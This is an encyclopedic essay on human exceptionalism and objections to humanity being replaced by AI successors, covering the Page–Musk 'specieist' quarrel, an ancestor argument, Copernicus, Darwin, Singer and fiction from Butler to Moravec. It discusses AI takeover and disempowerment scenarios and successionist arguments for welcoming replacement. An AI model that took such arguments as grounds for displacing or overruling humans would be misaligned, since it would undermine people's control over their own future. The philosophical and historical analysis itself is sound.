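# Human exceptionalism and resistance to being replaced by successor intelligences

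## The claim that humans reject their own replacement by reflex

Human replacement means that other intelligent beings take over humanity's leading place, whether or not humanity survives. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), and many people find it repugnant. Some thinkers hold that this repugnance is a reflex. They argue that any earlier species would have felt the same about its own replacement and would have been wrong, so the reaction is weak evidence that replacement would be bad. The best-known clash over the question was in July 2015 at Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley, California, where Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital minds.

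Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, set the scene by a fire pit after dinner, with other guests moving closer to listen. Page predicted that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case humanity was doomed, because the machines would destroy it. The insult followed. (Page's word is a variant of "speciesist", and speciesism means giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species alone.)

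Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded an institute that promotes AI safety research, was a guest and gives a fuller account of Page's reasons in *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017). He gives the date as 18 July. According to Tegmark, Page believed that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, that life can spread through the galaxy only in digital form, and that if people let digital minds be free, the outcome is almost certain to be good. Page used "specieist" to mean someone who ranks a life form lower merely because it runs on silicon instead of carbon. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Calling someone a specieist does not really answer this question, because a person can think silicon minds matter as much as any others and still doubt that the particular minds engineers build will turn out well.

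Accounts of the argument disagree about its date. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places it at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fortune (2023). Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* retells Isaacson's version, in which Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence, and Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light that nobody should snuff out. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told a court in April 2026 that the conversation took place in 2015, and that OpenAI, the AI company he helped found that year, exists because of Page's insult. The later date has better support, since Tegmark names the day and Metz and colleagues spoke to two of the guests. But the two men were close friends who often talked about AI late at night, and they may well have had this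 argument more than once.

Musk's position is now unclear. In October 2026 he posted that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) connects the post with successionism, the view that humanity should accept or welcome replacement by AI. Earlier in the year the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, had concluded that Musk would be content so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. Yet on 1 December Musk said that he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both develop, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026). He therefore represents neither side well, and the question is easier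 to discuss without him.

### What counts as replacement

A successor is any being or population that takes over from humans, whether artificial, biological or a mixture. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a mild case. AIs and humans live together peacefully for a while, some merge into cyborgs, and eventually the AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while most humans stay on Earth or die out. Either outcome counts as replacement, because even the humans who stay have lost their leading place.

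Alexander's grim case is a machine that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, with no consciousness and no curiosity beyond what making paperclips requires. This still counts as replacement, because a very capable agent has taken over. Some people would rather not use the word for anything so empty. A reader of economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, imagines automated factories that go on building self-driving Teslas after the last human has died, and asks whether that would be a good future or a loss to mourn. That is a fair question, but defining replacement as good would settle by wording what people actually disagree about. The podcast The Trajectory instead adds an adjective, using the name *Worthy Successor* for its series on posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future.

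Extinction with no successor is a simpler case than replacement. An asteroid kills every human, and nothing intelligent follows. One common objection to extinction is that all thought and feeling of the human kind or higher would stop. That objection does not apply if the successor thinks and feels.

In transformation, humans gradually become something else, with no separate rival. For example, people might replace failing brain tissue with electronics, a little more in each generation, until nobody has a biological brain. Émile Torres, who criticizes both transformation and replacement, distinguishes them in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026). Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans who are extensions of themselves, with minds uploaded to computers, while successionists want to build autonomous systems from scratch that displace humans as an invasive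 species displaces the animals of an island. Torres thinks that transforming some people would still end in replacing those who stay biological, because ordinary humans would use up resources and serve no purpose in a world run by posthumans.

Page combined the two ideas in 2015, when he predicted both that humans would merge with machines and that rival intelligences would compete. Alexander doubts that the merger will happen by default, since people have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops. In chess, teams of grandmasters and computer programs could beat programs alone for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, but then the human stopped adding anything. If Alexander is right, the merger will happen only if someone works to bring it about.

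In disempowerment, humans survive but no longer decide what happens to them. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who expects this to happen under a ruling AI that he hopes will be benevolent. He calls it "still much better" than what he fears most, which is that everyone might die. Musk made a similar forecast to The Economist in July 2026, saying that humans may not remain in charge and that it is hard to imagine a chimpanzee in charge of humans (Teslarati, *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*). Disempowerment by AI is normally replacement as well, because an AI that decides for humans has also taken their leading place. But replacement need not bring disempowerment, since Alexander's stay-at-homes could lose the galaxy and go on governing Earth.

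The remaining case is the ordinary turnover of generations, which replaces individuals with other humans, so humanity keeps its place. Everyone alive in 1850 has died, and other people now hold their posts and own their houses. *A case against successionism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats turnover as healthy, within limits, because the species would stagnate if each generation were too similar to the one before.

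In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is a later thing that resembles an earlier thing because the earlier one caused it to, and DNA is only one way of passing on the resemblance. AIs inherit human culture, so Hanson counts them as literal descendants. His readers objected that biologists use the word for offspring, and that stretching it gives nobody a reason to care about AIs the way people care about their children. Whichever side is right, an AI that takes over is a successor and its takeover is a replacement, so Hanson's argument bears on how people should feel about being replaced.

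### Feeling, judgement and action

People may "reject" replacement by feeling aversion to it, judging it bad, or acting to prevent it. In a thought experiment by Alexander, scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to Earth and learn from its messages that the aliens plan to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. Alexander asks whether humanity should use a microbe or computer virus that could defeat them, and bets that even Page would say yes. His own reason is that the aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property, and he adds that he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to take over by force. A person can therefore act in self-defence to prevent replacement without judging that an alien future would be worse than a human one.

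Teslo's lab employee combines judgement, feeling and action differently. He told her matter-of-factly, with little sign of aversion, that disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, yet he works at a company that is building the technology. Musk, who does report strong aversion, told The Economist that he had gone "from exhilaration to terror" over AI, and he put the odds of its contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. But he concluded that, since nobody can realistically stop the technology, it is better to keep building it and hope.

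Calling the rejection a reflex means, first of all, that people feel an aversion to a successor before they have looked at what it is like, and that their judgement then follows the aversion. A discussion on Overcoming Bias describes this kind of feeling, noting that unfamiliar and powerful things can make the hair on the back of the neck stand up. A reply in the same discussion says that such fear would be right if AIs ended up behaving like predators or parasites. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes something more like a social custom. He writes that the "socially prescribed" response to people who favour replacement is to call them delusional or mentally ill. A custom is different from an instinct, but either could lead people to reject a successor without considering its qualities.

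### Moral status, impartial value and agent-relative reasons

A being has moral status when its interests count for their own sake, so harming it wrongs the being itself and not merely its owner. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being this status. Joe Carlsmith observes in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* that critics of racism and speciesism usually appeal to something the groups share despite their differences, such as personhood or sentience (the ability to feel).

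Impartial value is value that is the same no matter who judges it. If a happy life has impartial value, the world is better for containing that life, and a human, an alien and a machine would all be correct to say so.

An agent-relative reason is one that holds for someone because of their own ties. A parent has such a reason to favour their child, and a stranger can recognise it without sharing it.

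Musk mixed the last two defences in his quarrel with Page. When he called human consciousness a precious flicker of light, he was claiming that it had impartial value and that the universe would be poorer without it. When he answered the insult by saying that he was pro-human and liked humanity, he was appealing more to attachment. Page accused him of ranking silicon life lower for no good reason, which is a charge about moral status. The charge bears differently on the two defences, because a human who sides with humans out of attachment need not deny that AIs have moral status, just as a parent who favours their own child need not think that other children matter less. One of Hanson's readers appeals to attachment directly, replying to his post on descendants that people care about particular humans they know and about humanity in general, but rarely about descendants as such.

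### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the case for discounting the reaction runs as follows.

1. Humans reject replacement whatever the successor is like.
2. Earlier species would also have rejected their own replacement, had they been able to consider it.
3. The replacement of those species was not bad.
4. So the human rejection is poor evidence that the replacement of humans would be bad.

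Step 1 is a psychological question about what people feel and judge, and whether their answer changes when the successor is described differently. Alexander uses himself as an example. He finds that he would still have a "residual core of resistance" even if the AIs were provably conscious, lived as distinct individuals and cared about art and philosophy.

Step 2 depends on natural history, specifically which species came before, how they were replaced and what sort of minds they had. A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *To Beat Aliens We Must Become Aliens* states the idea briefly, guessing that some pre-human hominids and some foragers would have resisted humanity's global dominance.

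Step 3 is an ethical claim, so fossils can't establish it. It depends on a view about what makes a replacement bad, and for whom. A reader's summary of Hanson's position on Overcoming Bias includes a related comparison: people today do not think their distant ancestors' very different values were much better than their own, so they have no particular reason to rank their own values far above those of their AI descendants.

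Step 4 is an inference about evidence. A fact supports a claim to the extent that the fact is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which here is

P(humans reject replacement | it would be bad) ÷ P(humans reject replacement | it would not be bad).

If humans reject replacement whatever the successor is like, both probabilities are close to 1. Their ratio is then also close to 1, so learning that people reject replacement barely changes the odds that it would be bad. Steps 2 and 3 form the ancestor argument, which is meant to provide past false alarms, cases in which the reaction would have occurred although nothing bad was coming.

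The conclusion is narrower than Page's. Someone could accept all four steps and still oppose the paperclip machine because it feels nothing, or oppose a peaceful AI out of attachment to humans. Page held that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. He would need a further argument about what those minds would be like to support that claim.

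## Human exceptionalism and the discoveries that challenged it

When Page called Musk a specieist, he implied that Musk had no reason to prefer humans beyond their being human. Many people who put humans first think they do have a reason. They hold some form of human exceptionalism, the view that humans differ from all other beings in a way that gives them special standing. The term covers several claims, and scientific discoveries have challenged only some of them, so the discoveries bear less on replacement than they seem to. According to a familiar story, discoveries since Copernicus have removed one reason after another for thinking humans special, and people have objected each time and lost. If the story is right, objections to AI successors look like the latest round, but parts of it are bad history.

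### A factual claim, a moral claim and a claim about purpose

The factual claim is that only humans have some capacity, such as reason or language. *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?* (2021) traces it to René Descartes and a few other seventeenth-century writers, who treated nature as mechanism but exempted humans because they can reason. The claim had an egalitarian side, since people who can all reason do not need clergy to think for them. In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes also predicted that no machine would ever reply sensibly to whatever anyone said in its presence, which chatbots now do routinely.

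The moral claim is that humans matter more than other beings, so a human's interest outweighs a similar interest of an animal or a machine. The claim about purpose is that the world exists for humans, or that humans were always meant to be the end point of its history.

A person can believe that only humans can reason, that humans matter most, or that everything else is there for human use, without believing the other two. People often treat each of these claims as following from the one before. But someone may think that only humans can do algebra and also that a pig's burn matters as much as an equally painful burn on a child. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended partiality towards one's own species without crediting humans with any unique capacity.

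The claim that the universe was made for humans did not depend on the Earth being at its centre. *The great Copernican cliché* (Danielson, 2001) gives two examples. Moses Maimonides, a twelfth-century Jewish philosopher, believed that the Earth was at the centre of the universe, but he warned his readers not to think that the heavenly spheres and the angels existed for their sake. Copernicus moved the Earth away from the centre and still told the pope that God had made the universe for us. The claim did not require humans to be the most intelligent creatures either. Christians of Copernicus's time believed in angels, and theologians rated the angelic intellect well above the human one.

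Each claim gives a different reason to resist replacement. If only humans can think or feel, any successor would leave the universe without thought or feeling. If humans simply matter more, replacement would be a loss even if the successor could think and feel. If the world exists for humans, replacement would defeat the world's purpose. An AI that plainly thought and felt would refute the factual claim but not the other two.

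### Speciesism and the humans who lack the capacity

Philosophers who defend the moral claim have usually tried to derive it from the factual one. Peter Singer attacked this reasoning in *Animal Liberation* (1975), which popularized the word "speciesism", coined five years earlier by the psychologist Richard Ryder. Singer regards speciesism as a prejudice comparable to racism and sexism. He argues that similar interests should count equally, whoever has them. A pig's pain would then count as much as similar human pain, but pigs would not have to be treated like people in every respect, since they have no interest in voting, for example.

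Singer argues that no capacity people cite, such as reasoning, language or a grasp of right and wrong, can be what makes humans matter more than animals, because some humans lack it. Newborn babies don't have these capacities, and some people with severe brain damage never will, while a healthy adult chimpanzee may do better than they do. Yet almost nobody thinks that these humans matter less than other humans, or that laboratories may use them as they use animals. Defenders who answer that these humans matter because they are human are relying on species alone, which is what Singer accuses them of doing.

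The argument shows only that common views about animals and about these humans are inconsistent. Someone could restore consistency by treating the humans worse. Singer wants people to treat animals better, but the comparison has offended many readers, including the philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities.

The usual reply is that the typical capacities of a species count. Carl Cohen, defending animal experiments in 1986, argued that humans are the kind of being that can reason about right and wrong, and that an individual who can't, because of age or injury, still belongs to that kind. This argument has some merit, since being unable to understand a sentence is a misfortune for an adult human but not for a dog.

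But it is hard to see why the abilities of other members of a species should determine how much an individual matters. The philosopher James Rachels imagined a chimpanzee that learns to read, speaks English and asks to attend university classes. It would be odd to turn the chimpanzee away on the grounds that normal chimpanzees can't read. Most people would judge it on its own abilities.

Even if Cohen's reply works, it protects babies but gives humans no priority over AIs whose typical members can reason. A defender could avoid this result by classing a reasoning AI as a computer program, since typical programs, such as spreadsheets and payroll systems, can't reason. But then whether humans have priority depends on how one sorts things into kinds, and no fact about the AI seems to settle that. Capacities may also never have been most people's real reason for putting humans first, since in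 experiments many people favour humans even over animals of equal intelligence.

### Copernicus and the lowest place in the universe

Sigmund Freud shaped the familiar story of how science challenged human exceptionalism. In *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis*, first published in German in 1917, Freud (1920) listed three blows that science had dealt to human self-love. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe. Darwin showed that humans are animals. Psychoanalysis, Freud thought, showed that the conscious self does not control its own mind. He wanted to explain why people disliked psychoanalysis, and the list likened his critics to those who had rejected Copernicus and Darwin.

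Danielson, a literary scholar, argues that before Copernicus educated people mostly saw the Earth's central position as a lowly one, whereas Freud assumed that people had taken it as a sign of their own dominance. In Aristotle's physics, heavy things fall towards the centre of the universe, and earth is the heaviest element, so the Earth lies at the bottom. Maimonides wrote that matter gets darker and more inert the nearer it lies to the centre. Dante put Satan there, frozen in ice. Giovanni Pico, in his *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, called the Earth "the excrementary and filthy parts of the lower world".

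Copernicus's followers thought he had raised the Earth's status. Galileo was pleased that the Earth was no longer the sump of the universe and could join the dance of the stars. Kepler believed God had made humans to study the heavens, and that they needed a moving observatory in the middle of the planets to do so. He felt sorry for the inhabitants of Jupiter, and supposed God had given them four moons to make up for living there.

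Some opponents complained about this promotion. In 1640 the English Copernican John Wilkins tried to answer the argument that the Earth must be at the centre, the worst place, because it consists of viler stuff than the heavens. Others argued from scripture, as Cardinal Bellarmine did in 1615, or from physics. The astronomer Tycho Brahe pointed out that if the Earth went round the sun, the stars should appear to shift over a year, and nobody could see them do it. His argument was decent, but his conclusion was false because the stars do appear to shift, though too slightly for astronomers to measure until the 1830s.

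Danielson finds the story that Copernicus humiliated humanity only from the 1650s onwards, in writers such as Bernard de Fontenelle, who had a character praise Copernicus for humbling human vanity. He suspects that once the sun was placed at the centre, people came to see the centre as a place of honour, and later writers assumed that people had always seen it that way. He also thinks the story flatters those who tell it, because it lets them feel superior for accepting that humans are nothing special.

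Stoffel (2022), in *A Persistent Myth*, agrees with most of this but thinks the correction has gone too far. Many people who believed in a central Earth were flattered that it stood still while the heavens turned around it, as if serving its inhabitants. During the shift to a Sun-centred system, some people already considered the centre a place of honour, so they may well have felt demoted. Danielson's sources are also nearly all scholars, and we don't know what sixteenth-century farmers thought of the centre. Still, Copernicus's theory is a poor example of a discovery that people rejected because it hurt their pride. Copernicus believed the claim about purpose himself and did not mean to challenge it.

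### Darwin and the ape's brain

The reaction to Darwin fits Freud's story of wounded pride much better. Samuel Wilberforce, the bishop of Oxford, expressed that pride openly in his 1860 review of *On the Origin of Species*, where he wrote that speech, reason and free will were irreconcilable with the "degrading notion" that humans came from brutes.

In 1857 Richard Owen, then the leading anatomist in Britain, placed humans in their own subclass of mammals, largely because he thought only human brains had three features: a rear lobe that extends over the cerebellum, a hollow inside that lobe, and a small ridge in the hollow, which anatomists then called the hippocampus minor. Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's ally, publicly contradicted him at Oxford in 1860. Over the next two years Huxley and others dissected apes and monkeys and found all three features. Owen eventually granted that apes have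 these parts in a less developed form, but he kept the separate subclass.

Owen lost because he had staked human uniqueness on a part of the brain that he claimed only humans had. A difference in size remained, since a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin concluded that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, is one of degree and not of kind. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, disagreed, but few biologists followed him. He thought that early humans had a far better brain than they needed to survive, and that some higher intelligence must have guided its growth.

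Huxley won the argument about the brain, yet he thought as highly of human beings as Owen did. In *Evidence as to Man's Place in Nature* (1863), he wrote that a vast gulf separates civilized people from the beasts, and that a shared bodily structure would not lessen anyone's reverence for human nobility. Pope Pius XII took a similar position in 1950, when he allowed scholars to investigate whether the human body had evolved but insisted that God creates each soul directly. Many Christians now believe that humans can have both animal ancestry and a special dignity, which Wilberforce had thought impossible.

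Freud thought people acquire the conceit that a gulf separates them from animals only as they grow up. He noted that small children are not surprised when animals talk in fairy tales, and that some peoples happily trace their ancestry to a totem animal. His anthropology is outdated, but if he was right about the children, at least this part of exceptionalism is learned, which is weak evidence against calling it a reflex.

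### Machines as the fourth blow

Bruce Mazlish, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in 1967 that machines belong on Freud's list. He described each blow as the end of a "discontinuity", a supposed break between humans and something else. Copernicus had closed the break between the Earth and the heavens, Darwin the one between humans and animals, and Freud the one between the rational mind and the rest of the mind. Byrne, in *Technology and Human Existence*, quotes Mazlish as saying that the fourth break, between humans and machines, "is no longer tenable, in spite of the shock to our egos". Mazlish argued that people can no longer understand themselves apart from their tools, and that the same concepts explain both brains and thinking machines. Like Freud, he saw himself partly as a therapist, and according to Byrne he thought a positive attitude towards machines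 was important for people's health.

He expanded the idea into a book, *The Fourth Discontinuity*, in 1993. Kirkus Reviews granted that people and machines have shaped each other, but considered the idea that they share an essential nature only a metaphor. That was reasonable at the time, but programs that converse and reason have since made the comparison much more literal, at least for intelligence. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) observes that many people can name the moment when AI disoriented them, often during an early long conversation with a chatbot. It uses the theorist Benjamin Bratton's phrase "Copernican trauma" for the discovery that intelligence is not tied to the human form.

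But a continuum between humans and machines does not imply that machines will take over. The writer Kevin Kelly keeps the two questions apart in The Technium's *The Fifth and Sixth Discontinuity*. He thinks that the boundary between living things and made things is disappearing, and he leaves open whether technology will displace the living or share the world with them. (He then adds a fifth discontinuity, between matter and information, and a sixth, about causation and objectivity, which suggests that the series is rather easy to extend.)

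Mazlish was less careful and, according to Publishers Weekly's summary of *The Fourth Discontinuity*, expected people to grow so mechanical in body and mind that something like a new species, "Homo comboticus", would replace "precomputer Man". The history of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud does not make this forecast of transformation more likely.

### Whether earlier mistakes show that people are mistaken now

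People were wrong to resist these discoveries, but that may be poor evidence that they are wrong to resist replacement too, because of how the examples were chosen. Freud chose two discoveries that scientists had already accepted and added his own. Plenty of other claims would have humbled people if they had been true, but nobody lists those among the great blows to human pride.

Around 1904 a Berlin horse named Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to tiny unintended movements by the questioner, and that it failed when the questioner did not know the answer. In the same years the astronomer Percival Lowell claimed that a civilization had built canals on Mars. Wallace wrote a book arguing that nobody lived there. By then he believed that the universe existed to produce the human mind, which gave him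 a strong motive to reject Lowell's claim, but his conclusion was correct.

The blow Freud credited to psychoanalysis has only partly held up. Psychologists now accept that much mental processing is unconscious, but most have dropped his theory that neuroses are diseases of the sexual function. So some of the people whose resistance he blamed on injured self-love had valid objections.

A fair test would collect all the claims that threatened human pride, both true and false, and compare how strongly people resisted each kind. Three examples fall far short of such a test. If people resisted both kinds equally, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and their resistance would not be evidence that they are wrong.

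The discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin also differ from replacement because they took away only a belief people held about themselves. The Earth had been moving all along, and Victorians who read Darwin still had their homes and children. People can carry on after losing a rank. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, a paper from March 2026, points out that no grandmaster has been able to beat the best chess engines for decades, and people still play chess.

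Replacement would change people's lives as well as their beliefs. The comparison with Wilberforce is fair for someone who objects only to machines being cleverer than humans, but not for someone who worries that their grandchildren may have no say in their own future, or may not exist.

Losing a factual argument does not settle the moral one, and here Singer's argument works in humans' favour. If babies have full moral standing without being able to reason, adults can keep theirs when machines reason better. But a person who says that humans matter most because only they can reason will need another reason once a machine can do it. If they produce a new one every time the old one fails, it becomes hard to believe that any of them was the real one. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* makes this complaint about what it calls a "human-chauvinistic" view of the intellect.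 It compares the view to a "god of the gaps", the kind of theology that credits God with whatever science has not yet explained, and so has to give up a claim whenever science finds an explanation.

### Defences that do not depend on a unique skill

One way to avoid that retreat is to base human standing on something other than skills, as the Catholic Church has long done. The Vatican's note on AI, *Antiqua et nova* (January 2025), states that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God and so does not depend on skills or achievements. That doctrine underlies the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo signed it on 15 May, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the letter that set out the Church's position on industrial labour.

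No AI system can refute this argument by doing well on a test. The argument also covers the babies and brain-damaged people in Singer's argument without appealing to what is typical of the species. The Church has always believed in angels, so it is also used to valuing humans alongside superior intellects. But the argument persuades only those who accept its premise about God, and that premise alone does not rule out that God might give another creature the same standing.

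Secular defenders of human exceptionalism need a different foundation. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom Danielson quotes with approval, denied that scientific objectivity requires people to measure their significance by their physical size or the shortness of their history. This rebuts a bad argument against human importance but gives no positive reason to believe in it.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) starts from Immanuel Kant, who urged people to use their own understanding and complained about those who let a book, a pastor or a physician think for them. The essay adds "a machine that proves for me" to Kant's list. It warns of a Middle Ages in reverse, in which knowledge again comes down from a non-human authority, through a new clergy, in a language that ordinary people can't read. The essay argues that such an authority can dictate but cannot judge, because judgement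 belongs to *humanitas*, the quality that gives human beings their value and that machines lack.

The part about judgement is another factual claim about what machines lack, and it could be disproved, as Owen's claim about the ridge was. The part about guardians is stronger because it does not depend on the guardians being stupid. Kant's pastor and physician had good minds, and his complaint applies to a wise machine as much as to a foolish one. It is a good reason to resist disempowerment but a weaker reason to resist extinction, because successors that thought for themselves would follow Kant's advice as well as any human could.

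## Objections to non-human successors from 1863 to 2026

In June 1863 Samuel Butler argued that people were building the machines that would succeed them as the dominant creatures on Earth. Butler, later a novelist, was a 27-year-old sheep farmer in New Zealand who had recently read Darwin. His letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, was titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and answered a question he had often heard people debate, about what sort of creature would succeed humans. He imagined the machines as guardians wiser than any pastor or physician, but still called for their destruction.

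According to Butler, machines evolve much as animals do, except that usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. The pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks extinct. Butler expects machines to surpass humans in power and self-control, and to be free of envy, greed and guilt. Humans will then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thinks people will probably be better off in that position, since humans treat their animals kindly on the whole, and machines will need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce.

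He then demands "war to the death" and wants every machine destroyed, without exception. Anyone who replies that this is impossible, he argues, only proves that humans are already slaves. His reasons are that people are becoming servants of their machines and that anyone who wishes the species well would want to be rid of the machines. Both reasons are hard to reconcile with the comfortable life he has just promised.

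### The Book of the Machines

Butler reworked the letter for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator finds a country that gave up advanced machinery centuries ago. A learned Erewhonian had persuaded the country to do so with a treatise called the Book of the Machines. He argues that an observer of the Earth when it was a hot, lifeless ball would have sworn that nothing conscious could ever come of it. The observer would have been wrong, so nobody should be sure that consciousness has now taken its last form. He fears the speed at which machines are changing rather than any existing machine, and he wants people to stop them while they still can.

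He also reports his opponents' arguments, which are good. They say the change will be so gradual that it will never shock anyone's sense of dignity, and that most people will accept whatever brings them better food and clothing at lower prices. They also argue that humans will be far better off than they are now, and that it would be foolish to turn down a benefit just because someone else gains more from it.

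The Erewhonian does not answer any of this. He writes that he has nothing in common with people who argue this way. The idea that anything could ever surpass his race horrifies him as much as the idea that his ancestors were not human. If he believed that even one of them, a million years ago, had been another kind of being, he would "lose all self-respect" and take no more pleasure in life. He feels the same about his descendants, and expects so many people to share this feeling that the country will destroy its machines.

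Butler's joke depends on Darwin's *The Descent of Man*, published the year before. His readers knew that they probably did have non-human ancestors, and those who believed it had mostly kept their self-respect. The Erewhonian's horror is therefore a poor guide to the past, and since he admits to feeling the same horror about the future, there seems little reason to trust it there. This is already the modern claim, without the probability theory, that the aversion is widespread, persists even when the successor is described as kind, and has been wrong before.

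Butler's false alarm differs slightly from the one in the modern ancestor argument. The modern version depends on how an ape-like ancestor would have felt about humans, which nobody can check. Butler considers how humans feel about the ancestor, and Wilberforce had put his disgust in writing. Butler's version therefore has better evidence, but its comparison is weaker because a long-dead ape can't take anything from anyone.

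It is also unclear whether Butler believed the conclusion, which rests on an analogy between how people feel about their ancestors and how they should feel about their successors. In a preface to the second edition, he denied that he had been laughing at Darwin and suggested that his target was the misuse of analogy.

In the novel, the treatise convinces enough people to start a civil war, which kills about half the population. The side opposed to machines fights with the best weapons it can invent. After winning, it destroys every invention of the previous 271 years, a cutoff it settles on after years of argument about a type of mangle popular with washerwomen.

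### Four kinds of objection

Since Butler, people have objected to successors on four main grounds, often several at once. Some fear being killed by the successors, and some fear losing control, or disempowerment. Others mind losing their standing, because humans would no longer be the cleverest or most admirable beings. Still others are attached to humanity as such and want the future to belong to humans, much as a family wants to keep its farm.

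To tell these apart, imagine that the people of some future century freely decide to have no children. They live long, safe lives, run their own affairs to the end, have their machines' sincere respect, and leave them the Earth. Someone who feared only that people would be killed, ruled or looked down on should be content with this outcome, so anyone who still thinks that something has gone badly wrong is attached to humanity as such.

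So only attachment is an objection to replacement itself, and the other grounds concern things that may or may not come with it. (People also object that a successor might feel nothing, but that is a complaint about a particular successor, and a different one would meet it.)

Objecting to a loss of standing is different from objecting to replacement. Being replaced includes losing the leading place, but humans could lose that place and stay in charge. In a 1951 BBC talk, Alan Turing said that even if people kept thinking machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, humans as a species would "feel greatly humbled". He added that in theory the pig or the rat might supersede humans too, but people no longer worried about this because they had lived with both for so long without either getting much cleverer.

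Butler's letter, with its talk of slaves and bondage, is mostly about loss of control. The Erewhonian's objection is harder to classify. He has heard that the machines will treat people well and has not disputed it, so his horror does not depend on anyone being harmed. His concern for self-respect suggests an objection based on standing, and his wish for both his ancestors and his descendants to be human suggests one based on attachment. His view is still closer to an objection to replacement itself than most of what other writers produced over the next century.

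### Čapek's Robots and Bernal's zoo

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in January 1921, introduced the word "robot". His Robots are artificial workers made of a flesh-like material, and their manufacturers want them to take over all human labour. When human workers rebel and smash them, governments arm the Robots against the workers, and then use them as soldiers. People stop having children. Eventually the Robots declare themselves stronger and more intelligent than humans, call humans parasites, and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

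The main fear in the play is of massacre, but Nana, an old nurse, has a simpler aversion. She loathes the Robots from the start, and points out that even the dog howls when it smells them. She turns out to be right that they are dangerous, but she would have loathed harmless Robots just as much, so her loathing gives her employers no useful warning.

Čapek did not treat replacement as the tragedy. In the epilogue of *R.U.R.*, two Robots fall in love, each offers to die in place of the other, and Alquist, the last human, sends them off as a new Adam and Eve. Čapek evidently wanted the audience to be glad that life and love would go on after humanity.

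Eight years later the crystallographer J. D. Bernal forecast a replacement that some humans would choose. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) he expected people to exchange their bodies for machinery until only their brains were left, kept in cylinders and wired together to form a compound mind. He admitted that such a being would seem monstrous to anyone who had not thought about it, but he considered it the logical outcome of present humanity.

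Bernal did not expect everyone to go along with this, so he foresaw a split between altered and unaltered humans. If both kinds stayed on Earth, he thought the altered ones might have to reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence. He thought it would be more convenient for the altered humans to live in space and leave Earth to the unaltered. The planet might then become a "human zoo", run so intelligently that its inhabitants would never realise they were there for observation and experiment. He thought people might revolt against science, but he expected the scientists to be on their way to the stars by then.

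The zoo is a useful case because it isolates loss of control. Its inhabitants are safe, they remain human, and they do not feel humbled because they don't know about their keepers. Most people would still dislike the arrangement, and with good reason, because somebody else makes the decisions and hides this from the inhabitants.

### Moravec, Joy and de Garis

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed replacement in *Mind Children* (1988), where he expected the human race to be usurped by "its own artificial progeny". He thought people could join these successors by copying their minds into machines, because he saw a person as a pattern that could survive without the body, which he called "jelly". But he granted that this immortality would not last. To keep up with competitors, a copied person would have to discard one part of themselves after another, until their old memories and interests sat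 unused in an archive.

Moravec also expected the machines to treat humans as their parents. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), the political scientist Charles Rubin replies that they would more likely see a beaten competitor as "prey". He argues that human morality suits human biology, and that beings with a different nature may see no point in it. Rubin cites Butler's satire and takes it seriously. He treats the Erewhonians' destruction of their machines as an obvious response and suggests that the time to act may be before the machines show what they can do.

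Rubin makes his own ancestor argument against Moravec. A distant ancestor of humans, a large-eyed lemur, could not have imagined a good human life. In the modern world it would react with fear and confusion, as humans would in Moravec's future. A successionist can rightly answer that the lemur's panic is no evidence against the modern world, but Rubin's point is that Moravec's enthusiasm is no better as evidence, because people who understand so little of a future have no basis for calling it attractive either.

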